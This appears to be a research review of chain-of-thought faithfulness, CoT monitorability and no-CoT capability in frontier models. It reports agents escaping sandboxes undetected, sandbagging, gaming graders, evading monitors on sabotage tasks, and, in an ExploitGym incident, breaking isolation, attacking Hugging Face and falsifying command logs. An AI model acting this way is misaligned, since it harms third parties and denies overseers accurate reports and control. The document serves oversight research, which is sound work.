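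The models that had only been pretrained rose from 16% to 97% over the same range. Gemma 3 and Llama 3 showed the same rise, though Llama 3 reached only 73% at 8 billion parameters. On problems with four or more swaps, the twelve models that could do the task with written steps were right 4.1% of the time when they answered immediately, no better than guessing. With written steps, the largest Qwen3 model solved every 4-swap problem and nearly every 24-swap problem.

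Ability at the task explained most of the differences between models. Models whose own steps were more accurate followed edits to their steps more often (r = 0.99), and a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters behaved much like a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion. Training after pretraining made almost no difference, except at 1.7 billion parameters, where it also greatly improved the model's ability at the task. The OLMo 2 models never became good enough at the task to show whether more pretraining data changes how much the answer depends on the written steps.

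Such a strong correlation calls for caution, because a model that can't keep track of the boxes can't follow an edit either. Xin therefore looked separately at problems where the model's own steps were correct up to the edit. On these problems, larger models among the twelve capable ones still followed edits more often (a rank correlation of 0.80). This check only partly separates dependence on the written steps from ability, because a small model that gets the first steps right may still lose track in the later ones.

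The responses that did not follow the edit suggest that this happened often. The smallest Qwen3 model in the table returned to the correct solution in only 3% of cases, and no model did so in more than 6%. In most of its other cases, the smallest model produced a different wrong arrangement or nothing usable. Small models were not working the answer out internally. Larger models were mainly better at carrying the written state forward without error. The firmest result is for the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, which could do the task very well in writing, could not do it otherwise, and almost always gave the answer that the text implied.

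The study covers one artificial task, one kind of edit and models of up to 14 billion parameters, small by 2026 standards. Xin also switched off the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode, so they wrote short, rigid lists of steps instead of the long, exploratory chains that an overseer of a current system would read. When a model's answer follows an edit to its steps, this shows that the text influenced the answer, but as Xin notes, it does not rule out other computation alongside the text.

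### Recovering from a written error

*Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) seems to point the opposite way. Aravindan and Kejriwal gave 13 models the beginning of a correct solution to a school mathematics problem, corrupted in one of five ways. A wrong calculation reduced accuracy the most on average. Accuracy fell by 58 percentage points for Ministral 3B, 56 for Gemma 3 4B and 35 for Llama 3.1 8B, but by only 7 for GPT-5.2 and 3 for Qwen3 235B. Larger models were much less likely to be misled by the error, whereas Xin's larger models followed it more faithfully.

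Two of their problems illustrate the difference in accuracy. In one, a boy has 14 buttons, receives 42 more and gives half of them away. The corrupted solution gave the sum as 54 instead of 56, and GPT-4o mini halved 54 and answered 27. In the other, a woman has $7 less than $40, and the corrupted solution gave this as $89. Gemini 3 Flash called the $89 a typo, recalculated it as $33 and reached the correct total.

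Gemini 3 Flash gave the right answer because it had read the corrupted line and checked it. A test that records only whether the final answer changed could not distinguish this from ignoring the text. Robustness to errors is how often a model reaches the right answer after a bad step, which is different from dependence, or whether the text determines the answer. A model that writes out a correction still depends on its text, including the new lines that contain the correction, and an overseer can read those lines too.

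Xin offers a further reason why the two results are compatible. A wrong sum usually contradicts figures that are still in the question, so a capable model can redo it. Xin argues that a model could recover from a box edit only by reworking all the earlier swaps without writing them down. This overstates the difficulty, because in the worked example the line before the edit is still correct, and applying a single swap to it would expose the mistake. The largest Qwen3 model solved 58% of two-swap problems with no written steps, so it could probably have noticed many of the edits. Perhaps it didn't check because it was copying a fixed format that had no place to express doubts.

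The model sizes tested in the two studies also hardly overlap. Most of the models that recovered best in the mathematics problems had far more than 14 billion parameters. The small models that both studies tested, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, were easily misled in both. Nobody has yet shown whether a very large model would follow a box edit.

The evidence for reasoning models is more direct. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters partway through their chains of thought. They inserted wrong steps, invented facts, random characters or unrelated text, then let the model continue. They used only problems that all nine models had originally solved, including tracking seven shuffled objects, which closely resembles the box task. In most settings, the models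 recovered almost every time. Larger models did better, and early interruptions did more harm.

Short expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", were central to these recoveries. Rewording the chain in a way that removed them lowered accuracy, and recovering from noise could more than triple a chain's length. With the reasoning mode on, these models would probably follow far fewer of Xin's edits, but that alone would not show that they could do without the text, because they corrected themselves by writing more.

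Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, left no room for written corrections. They corrupted one step, for instance by changing 15 × 2 = 30 to 15 × 2 = 32, deleted everything after it and measured how much the model's preference for the correct answer shrank:

loss = 100 × (preference with the intact chain − preference with the corrupted chain) / preference with the intact chain

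Ye and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B lost 97% of its preference for the correct answer on school mathematics. When Aravindan and Kejriwal let the same model keep writing on problems from the same collection, it still got 61% of them right. The difference is consistent with the idea that recovery depends on further writing, but the two studies measured different things. Ye and colleagues also acknowledge that part of the loss comes from the deleted steps rather than the error.

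Their results on a set of logic puzzles show that model size is not the only influence. Three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters solved nearly all the puzzles, yet the loss of confidence in the correct answer was 84% for DeepSeek-Coder, 21% for Llama and −52% for Gemma 2. The negative figure means that Gemma became more confident in the correct answer when its reasoning contained an error.

### When larger models depend less on their text

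The findings on size fit together if a model's dependence on written steps is determined by how hard the task is for that model. Larger models depend less on the text when they can do the task without it. When a task takes more successive steps than a model can manage internally, the model has to use the text, and a more capable model uses it more reliably. Most of the 2023 tests were fairly easy for a model with 175 billion parameters, which answered 96% of the easiest science questions correctly without written reasoning. Box problems with four or more swaps were too hard for every model Xin tested.

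The two-swap problems are a borderline case. Accuracy on them without written steps rose from 9% to 58% as the Qwen3 models increased in size. Xin predicts that dependence on such short chains will eventually fall, but the study does not report a fall.

Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, tested the same idea without changing the size of the model. They gave four models the same exam questions in eight languages. Models have seen far less Yoruba than English, so they can recall fewer facts in it. On knowledge questions, replacing one word of the reasoning with its opposite shifted the probability of the answer in 4% of English cases and 35% of Yoruba cases. They found no comparable trend on mathematics and logic questions, which a model has to work out in any language.

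The evidence for this explanation has some gaps. Only 35% of the Yoruba responses were usable, compared with 97% in English, and the models had at most 8 billion parameters. Within a single language, a model's less confident answers did not depend more on the reasoning than its more confident ones, which suggests that uncertainty about the answer is not the whole cause.

The pattern also appears in much larger reasoning models. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion) in *Reasoning Theater*. They stopped each chain at many points and made the model answer immediately, while a second model read the same text and judged whether the text had reached an answer yet. On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the forced answers usually matched the final ones from the beginning, long before the second model could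 tell the answer from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the forced answers and the second model's judgments both started near chance and improved together.

Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch as the difference between the two rates of improvement. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.505 on the recall questions and 0.010 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, the figures were closer, at 0.334 and 0.185, so some mismatch remained even on the harder science questions. The researchers also compared DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models trained on its output. On the recall questions, they could generally read the final answer from the activations earlier in the larger models, as one would expect if those models already had more of the answers in their weights.

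On an easy question, an overseer may therefore read a long chain that looks like deliberation when the model had the answer from the start. The overseer can't tell this from the chain's length. A better check is to test whether the model can answer without writing out steps, which frontier models can do for a growing range of tasks.

### Dependence within a single chain

Even when a model needs its reasoning, it may not need all of it. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, selected reasoning chains that had clearly helped the model and made it answer after each sentence. Usually, a single sentence took the model from uncertainty to its final answer, and the sentences after it changed almost nothing. On average, that sentence came 43 to 68% of the way through the chain in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the test, and only 13 to 23% of the way through in a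 Gemma 4 model.

Researchers tested whether gpt-oss-20b's answers depend on its written steps by corrupting a fifth of the numbers in its solutions to competition mathematics problems. The model kept its original answer in 61% of runs when the corrupted numbers came before the turning point and it had to answer at that point, compared with 95% when they came after it. In the later text, the model often seemed to question or recheck its result, but this hardly ever affected the answer.

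Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, scored individual reasoning steps in models of up to 1.1 trillion parameters. They slightly altered the numbers in a step, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the earlier steps also altered, and measured how much the probability of the final answer changed. They counted a step as decorative if the average change was at most half a percentage point. By this standard, nearly 60% of the steps that Qwen3.6-35B wrote on a set of mathematics problems were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and almost 30% for the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super.

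Larger models generally wrote fewer decorative steps, which is further evidence against a simple rule that dependence on the written steps falls as models get larger. But the decorative steps were scattered among steps that affected the answer, and they included intermediate calculations and self-checks that looked genuine, so a reader could not identify them by position or wording.

A step that has no effect on the answer can still be informative. Lanham and colleagues point out that reasoning written after a model has settled on an answer may correctly describe how the model reached it. A model may also use every line of its working but leave out the consideration that decided its choice. Researchers investigate this by planting hints in the question and checking whether the reasoning mentions them.

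## What the text reveals and what monitors gain from it

A researcher who plants a hint in a question knows one thing that may have influenced the model. Influences from training are much harder to check, because nobody has a list of them. Hint tests therefore give the cleanest evidence on whether a model's visible reasoning discloses what influenced it, although most of the influences they cover are simple.

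### Hint tests

Suppose a model answers 8 to the baker problem, but answers 18 when a researcher adds a note saying that a professor thinks the answer is 18. If its chain of thought includes a line such as "the professor says 18, so I may have misread the question", the model has disclosed the hint. If the chain contains only arithmetic that leads to 18, a reader would take the answer for an ordinary mistake.

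Over many questions, the researcher can calculate a rate:

disclosure rate = (switches to the hinted answer where the reasoning mentions the hint) / (switches to the hinted answer that the hint caused)

The denominator should exclude answers that switch to the hinted option by chance, which sometimes happens because a program picks each token partly at random. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 answers switch to the hinted option and 90 of those chains mention the hint, for a raw rate of 30%. If 30 answers would have switched anyway, the hint caused only 270 switches, and the rate is 90 / 270, or 33%.

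Miles Turpin and colleagues ran the best-known early tests of this kind in 2023, on chat models that reasoned only when prompted to. In one version, the correct option in every worked example was (A). The models often picked (A) for the new question and justified it with a plausible argument that didn't mention the pattern. In April 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried several kinds of hint on two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Both usually failed to mention a hint they had used, so training models to write long chains of thought had not solved the problem. Korbak and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that chains of thought are incomplete.

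A model can easily leave a simple hint out of its written reasoning because using the hint takes almost no work. It can carry "18" from the note to the answer through attention, with no intermediate result to write down. METR objected in August 2025 that such tests therefore reveal little about the behaviour overseers worry about most. It gave models hints that were harder to use, such as a note saying that the answer is the remainder when 4,389 × 27 is divided by 13. The remainder is 8, but many models would need to work it out in writing, where a reader would see a calculation that has nothing to do with rolls or trays.

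When the hints were too complex for the models to use without writing, METR found that the reasoning almost always showed the models using them. Even when a model never acknowledged using a hint, a reader looking for signs of it could often find them in the reasoning. This supports the argument from necessity, at least for puzzles with one planted influence. But a hint that a 2025 model had to work through in writing may be simple enough for a later model to use internally. The result also concerns cases in which the written steps reveal the influence, and the steps that a model with a hidden aim needs to write might all look innocent.

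### Why monitorability is a better target than faithfulness

Nobody can check whether written reasoning is completely faithful. That would require a readable account of the computation inside the model's layers, and an overseer with one would hardly need the chain of thought.

Overseers usually have narrower questions. UK AISI wants monitoring to detect mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved. A coding agent could fail every hint test and still be easy to catch if it writes that it will change the program's tests because it cannot fix the program. Conversely, a chain of thought could be accurate in every line and contain nothing the overseer needs to know.

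Monitorability also depends on who is reading. A weak monitor may miss a sign that a stronger one would notice in the same text, so researchers always measure a model and a monitor together. They need at least two figures:

recall = misbehaving runs that the monitor flags / all misbehaving runs

false positive rate = honest runs that the monitor flags / all honest runs

A monitor that flags every run has perfect recall but is useless. Even a low false positive rate can be a problem when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs a day and misbehave in 100 of them. A monitor with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 90 of those runs and 999 of the others, so only about one alarm in 12 is real. At a false positive rate of 0.1% and the same recall, nearly half of the alarms would be real.

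How much a false alarm matters depends on how the system responds. Korbak and colleagues say it can block a flagged action, replace it with a safer one, or send it for closer review. If the action was harmless, a review wastes some time, but a block stops useful work.

Reasoning can improve both figures. An agent that deletes a folder of log files may be freeing up disk space, as its user asked, or removing evidence. If agents write down their reasons, the monitor may be able to clear the honest one and flag the dishonest one, even though their actions are identical. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) gives cheating as an example of a problem that reasoning may make easier to detect. METR wants such measurements to guide decisions about how much and what kind of monitoring a powerful agent needs.

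OpenAI researchers proposed three kinds of test in *Monitoring Monitorability*. In an intervention test, researchers change something in the prompt, as in a hint test, and check whether a monitor can identify the effect. A process test checks whether the text shows how the model reached its answer. In an outcome-property test, researchers know something about the result, such as that the agent completed a secret harmful task alongside its official one, and check whether a monitor can tell this from the reasoning.

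All three need a correct label for every run, which is often hard to get for realistic agents. An agent may have started a harmful task and abandoned it, or done damage by accident. If researchers label such a run wrongly, they will count a correct alarm as false or a miss as correct.

### What monitors gain from reasoning

To find out how much the reasoning helps monitors, researchers give them different parts of the same record. OpenAI used the three monitors in this table for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on its new model's safety. The last column applies them to the agent that deletes log files.

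| Monitor | What it sees, besides the agent's instructions | What it can learn about the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| CoT-only | The chain of thought | The agent's reason, if it wrote one |
| Action-only | Outputs, tool calls and their results | Which files the agent deleted, and when |
| Full-context | Both | Both, including whether the stated reason fits the action |

*Monitoring Monitorability* found that, in practical settings, monitors did better when they could read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions. The models it tested were generally, but not perfectly, monitorable. Longer chains were typically easier to monitor, perhaps because each step gives the model another chance to write something revealing.

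One experiment in *Monitoring Monitorability* comes close to answering whether capability from text is easier to oversee than capability from weights. It compared a larger model at low reasoning effort with a smaller, about equally capable model at higher effort. The smaller model was more monitorable. It had less capability in its weights and made up for this by reasoning more in text, which the monitor could read. However, this additional reasoning meant that the smaller model used more computing power overall.

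This trade works when the larger model runs at low effort, because a smaller model can then match it by writing more. If a customer needs the largest model at its highest setting, there may be no smaller model that can match it, however much it writes. The experiment measured ordinary monitorability, and a small model that had learned to write misleading chains of thought might lose its advantage.

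An agent's visible reasoning is particularly useful to weak monitors. Developers often want a monitor that is cheaper than the agent it watches, or one that they trust more because it is less capable. When the researchers let a weak monitor think for longer about a strong agent, detection improved. Each increase in thinking helped more when the monitor could also read the agent's chain of thought. A monitor that sees only actions has to work out what the agent was trying to do, and some of that may be beyond it. The chain of thought gives it more to reason about.

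The researchers also asked models follow-up questions and gave the monitor the reasoning behind the models' replies, which further improved detection. A follow-up can reveal something the original reasoning left out, such as why the agent opened a particular file. But the model writes this new reasoning knowing that someone is asking, so it could be a justification made up afterwards.

### When actions are enough

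Many harms require an action that leaves a record. An agent cannot delete a database, send money or publish a password without issuing a command, and a monitor that recognises the command does not need the agent's reasons for issuing it. Action monitoring also works when the agent wrote no reasoning.

UK AISI tested whether models could escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what an agent can reach, while a monitor checked their operations without reading their reasoning. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), by the Chinese technology news service Phoenix Tech (凤凰网科技), reports the results. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The newest model tested, which the institute identified only by the code name DERWENT, reached 32%.

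These percentages leave out the runs in which a model refused to try. The institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off, and the model refused in 64% of its runs. If it refused equally often in the least protected sandbox, about 16% of all its runs there ended in an undetected escape (0.36 × 0.45). The percentages also depend on both how well a model escapes and how well it avoids alarms, so they do not measure the monitor's error rate alone.

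The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex operations. This resembles METR's finding about complex hints, except that here the agent had to spread its work over many actions rather than many lines of reasoning. An overseer who sees only actions has the most trouble when a harmful act is short and looks routine. Reasoning might show the act's purpose, but a capable model can carry out a short act without much reasoning.

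The test was part of the institute's wider effort to track monitorability over time. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 interviews with experts from AI developers, government, non-profit organisations and universities for *Loss of Oversight*, and predicted that the foundations of oversight would erode unless someone intervened. By December, Taylor and colleagues had found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网科技, the institute still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

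### When only the reasoning can help

Some misbehaviour involves no suspicious action. An important example is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. If a model answers 18 to the baker problem, it may have forgotten the sale, or it may have worked out the correct answer and given 18 instead, and the output is the same either way. A tester might suspect sandbagging if the model had solved harder problems of the same type, but would need many results and some idea of what the model should be able to do. A single line in the chain of thought could show whether the model made a mistake or hid the correct answer.

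Testers also want to know whether a model behaves well only because it thinks it is being tested. They cannot tell from the good behaviour alone, since they would see it in either case. OpenAI looks for "verbalized metagaming", which is reasoning in the chain of thought about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. It classifies a case as "oversight gaming" if the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test is supposed to measure.

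Six days after publishing the Astra system card, OpenAI revised this part to emphasise that it had measured only metagaming that models put into words. This matters when comparing two generations, because a lower count in the newer model may mean that it thinks less about being graded, or that it does the same thinking without writing it down.

A monitor that relies on the text in this way risks being reassured by an innocent explanation. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitors can fail when the reasoning is almost the only evidence of misbehaviour. A full-context monitor is better protected when it can compare the explanation with actions, but in a case of sandbagging it usually has only the wrong answer for comparison.

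### Less to read in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported that it was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the evidence is that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, even in tests where OpenAI did nothing to encourage the model to avoid its monitors.

The decline also affected monitors that could see everything. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra's full-context monitorability was significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most output lengths. Astra tends to write less, and shorter chains are usually harder to monitor, but brevity can't fully explain a difference between outputs of the same length. Astra's greater ability to work without writing out its reasoning is probably part of the explanation.

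The average combines very different results across tests. On some tests, monitors caught about as much with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol. Action-only monitors did better with Astra than with earlier models. An overseer who mainly worries about destructive commands has therefore lost less than one who wants to detect sandbagging.

When OpenAI pushed Astra to avoid detection, the model could underperform on tests without being noticed and sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text, and suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

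Lower monitorability also makes other safety results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents this as a sign of better alignment. But the number of correct flags also depends on the monitor's recall, which is the share of misbehaving runs it catches. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in 100 runs and the monitor caught 90% of them, for 90 flags. If recall fell to 60% for Astra, 45 flags would correspond to 75 misbehaving runs, so misbehaviour would have fallen by a quarter while flags fell by half.

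Those recall figures are hypothetical, and the true effect could be much smaller because severe misbehaviour by a coding agent tends to involve actions, which monitors could still read well. OpenAI cautioned in September that readers should consider its alignment results together with the limitations of its monitoring.

OpenAI has nevertheless extended its use of monitors. It checks full records of Astra's work inside the company, including chains of thought, and monitors all external use in which the model can use tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the computing power this requires as significant. OpenAI regards the model's alignment as its main protection against misbehaviour and monitoring as an additional layer that also shows where alignment needs work.

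### Reading the reasoning after an incident

The largest test so far of reasoning text as evidence happened by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into software through a specified weakness. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

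For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, many of them millions of tokens long. They could not question the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident, so they had to work out the agents' motives from what the agents had written at the time.

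The agents' reasoning suggested that the main purpose of the attack was to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the required way, so they wanted to fool the scorer. Without the reasoning, an observer could easily have thought the agents were trying to steal the benchmark's answers. The table shows the reasons, sometimes several per agent, that the investigators' analysis found for 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour.

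| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

An AI system classified the primary motive of around 60 of the agents as understanding the scorer, and that of roughly 30 as finding solutions or other agents' records. METR warns that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that nobody had time to check the labels in detail.

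The reasoning also helped establish what the agents knew. Many wrote that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, and some questioned whether the attack was ethical. These doubts rarely changed what the agents did, though one decided not to take part. The records of their actions show that no agent alerted a human, and a search of the whole set of chains of thought found only three to six genuine examples of an agent considering it.

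The reasoning also explained actions that might look like technical faults in a log. A number of agents crashed or ended their own runs, and their chains of thought show some of them deciding to give up their own chance of success for an experiment that could only help the others. The investigators could learn part of this from the messages between agents. But one agent considered keeping a discovery from the others, because someone might close the gap if many of them used it, and an agent would have little reason to post that thought on the message board.

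The chains of thought also provided further evidence that particular command outputs were false. Agents learned to falsify the records of some of their own commands, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified entries. The ones that the investigators found were small and obvious tests. In some, the agent remarked in its reasoning that the false output had appeared as planned. A monitor that saw only actions could also have found signs of the falsification, because the steps agents took to set it up are visible in the transcripts.

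The agents showed no comparable interest in falsifying their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. The investigators do not know why, but they think OpenAI's policy of trying not to train on chains of thought may have taught the agents that nobody scores their reasoning. This evidence was good partly because the agents did not treat their reasoning as something to protect, and agents that did might leave much less evidence.

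The investigators could conclude less about aims the agents did not write about. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and in every case the investigators saw, the stated aim was to trick the automated scorer. Agents very rarely wrote about hiding anything from people. This is some evidence that they were not trying to, but the investigators could not rule out that their searches had missed stronger examples.

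The amount of text was also a problem. Three investigators could not read 1,300 such transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described another agent's use of stolen login details without making clear that it had acted maliciously. GPT-5.6 Sol had also supplied about 5% of the agents in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. People also found even short extracts hard to understand without a great deal of context, and the published account marks its reading of some passages as uncertain.

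Rein (2026) observes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that current systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, and that the evidence in their reasoning and logs has made misbehaviour much easier to notice. In a case at OpenAI that Rein links to, a monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began to review the incident three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Rein argues that developers should treat everything an agent writes, including its reasoning, as untrusted, and protect the systems that record and display it as critical security infrastructure.

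## What stronger models can do without written reasoning

A CoT monitor can miss whatever a model does without writing it down. A model's no-CoT capability is what it can do when it must answer without any written reasoning.

### Measuring no-CoT capability in human working time

Researchers usually report a no-CoT time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time without written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also known as *Think Fast*, covers 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), and 43 benchmarks, with tasks ranging from mathematics and coding to questions about scheming. The researchers used prompts written for each benchmark and limits on the output format to keep the models from writing anything before their answers. One of their two measures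 of a question's difficulty was the average time people need to solve it.

Random guessing gets 25% of four-option questions right, so the researchers rescale accuracy to make guessing count as zero. An accuracy of 62.5% on these questions then counts as 50%.

Success usually falls gradually as tasks get longer. The researchers fit an S-shaped curve to the results:

share solved = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

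Here t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and k describes how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the share is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%.

Suppose a model solves 80% of 1-minute tasks and 20% of 16-minute tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. Making a task 16 times longer divides the odds by 16, so k is 1. The odds are even at 4 minutes, so the time horizon is 4 minutes, although none of the tasks was 4 minutes long.

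Redwood Research estimated a time horizon of roughly three minutes for GPT-5.5 and found that horizons have doubled about once a year since 2019. The three-minute estimate is very uncertain, with a range from under one minute to about an hour. For mathematics alone, *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (Greenblatt, 2025) found a horizon of 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and that horizons doubled every nine months.

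### GPT-6 Astra and the limits of the test

The fit works well only if the tests include tasks that the model fails. Suppose a stronger model solves 98% of the 1-minute tasks and 90% of the 16-minute tasks. The same formula gives a horizon of nearly 10 hours, far longer than any task it attempted. If it had solved 92% of the 16-minute tasks, the horizon would be more than 28 hours, nearly three times as long.

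*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* tested the model without written reasoning on 37 of the *Think Fast* benchmarks. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, compared with four for GPT-5.5. On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, a curve of success rate against task length gave a time horizon of 2.5 hours, meaning that Astra would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person that long. But the curve was so flat (k = 0.276) that it also implied a success rate of about 27% on tasks that take a person 96 hours.

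To correct for the missing long tasks, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would fail all of them. The horizon fell to about 19 minutes. When they instead removed the benchmarks that were too easy, they got 9.2 minutes, which is probably an underestimate because this method discards Astra's best results. They believe the true figure is between 8 minutes and 1 hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

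One commenter objected that the upper limit comes almost entirely from the assumed failures, and thought Astra might well solve half of a new set of 2-to-4-hour tasks. The researchers replied that Astra already does badly on some much shorter tasks, such as sudoku, so it would presumably fail longer versions. But they admit that they guessed the number of imaginary benchmarks. With only three, at 4, 8 and 16 hours, the estimate rises to 43 minutes and the upper end of its range to about 5 hours.

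The results also differ greatly by type of task. The last column of this table gives the horizon on each benchmark, with its 95% range.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 accuracy | Astra accuracy | Astra's no-CoT time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% | 24 minutes (17 to 41) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 1% | 55% | 6 minutes (3 to 96) |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 1.5 minutes (1.3 to 1.7) |
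| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | 1.2 minutes (0.8 to 2.1) |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% | 28 seconds (23 to 34) |
| KenKen (number grids) | 3% | 15% | 15 seconds (7 to 25) |

A single horizon for Astra therefore obscures large differences between kinds of task. The model can solve competition problems that take a good student 20 minutes, yet it fails most number grids that people finish in under a minute. This may be because filling in a grid requires many deductions in sequence, while a mathematics problem can often be solved with one good idea, which the weights may already contain.

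A model that needs to hide a plan must succeed more than half the time. At a success rate of 80%, Astra's horizon on the short-answer benchmarks is about 1 minute without the imaginary tasks and 1.5 minutes with them. This 80% horizon hardly depends on the disputed assumption.

Readers of the estimate disagreed about how dangerous such a horizon is. One argued that in four minutes a person could wonder whether to escape and think of harmless-looking ways to explore the possibility. Another thought that even 15 to 60 minutes would be too short to evade good monitors or plan an ambitious project, but worried about the trend. A model can have many short unwritten thoughts during a long task, but ten of them do not simply add up to one long thought, because an ordinary transformer can pass results from late layers back to early ones only through the text.

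### Recall, shortcuts and filler

A model may score highly without written reasoning because it remembers the answers. This can happen through contamination, when its training data includes the test problems or close copies of them. Contamination can inflate any benchmark score, but it matters particularly here because a model can recall an answer without writing any steps. Changing the numbers in the problems is a good way to check for it.

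This affects one of the most striking results for Astra, an estimate that its no-CoT time horizon in mathematics is about 30 minutes, far above those of earlier OpenAI models. The estimate comes from an external evaluation by UK AISI, which OpenAI included in the model's system card. UK AISI had limited time for its tests and warned that contamination may have inflated the figure. The estimate of 24 minutes for competition mathematics is fairly close, but contamination could have raised both figures if both tests used problems with published solutions.

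Even so, Astra would be an ordinary model for its time only if most of its score came from memory. If Greenblatt's doubling time of nine months had held after Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model in September 2026 would have had a horizon of around 7 minutes.

*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* looks at a different kind of task, in which a model has to recall one fact to find the next. For example, to give the atomic number of the element named after Marie Curie's native country, a model has to get from Curie to Poland, then to polonium, then to 84. The post reports that Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at such questions when neither model writes anything down, though Astra still fails some of the hardest. A model can sometimes take a shortcut. Curie discovered polonium, so it could get from her to the element without thinking of Poland. The post describes such shortcuts as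 unlikely for most of the questions, but does not test this systematically.

Meaningless text can now help as well. In the 2023 experiments at Anthropic, replacing the reasoning with dots gave no advantage over answering immediately. The researchers who estimated Astra's horizon raised the model's accuracy in competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points by adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt, though this made little or no difference on several other benchmarks. Like a longer question, the extra tokens let the model do more work in parallel but not more steps in sequence.

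### Switching the reasoning off from outside

OpenAI can run Astra with its reasoning switched off, but it does not offer this setting to the public. The researchers who estimated Astra's horizon instead chose low reasoning effort and prompted the model to answer from memory. OpenAI's interface reports how many hidden reasoning tokens each answer used, and the count was zero for all 71,000 answers. This is good evidence that Astra answered without written reasoning if the count is accurate, which outsiders cannot verify. Astra's occasional failures on hard multi-hop questions support the count, since a model using hidden reasoning at length would probably have answered them correctly.

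Other models keep reasoning when researchers ask them not to. Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of a December analysis, describes how the analysis dealt with this for Claude models. The analysis left out any model that reasoned on more than 10% of the questions. For the remaining models, it counted each answer with reasoning as wrong, which lowers their scores slightly. A model that reasons on 8% of the questions and gets 60% of the others right would score about 55%.

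### OpenAI's study of the model lifecycle

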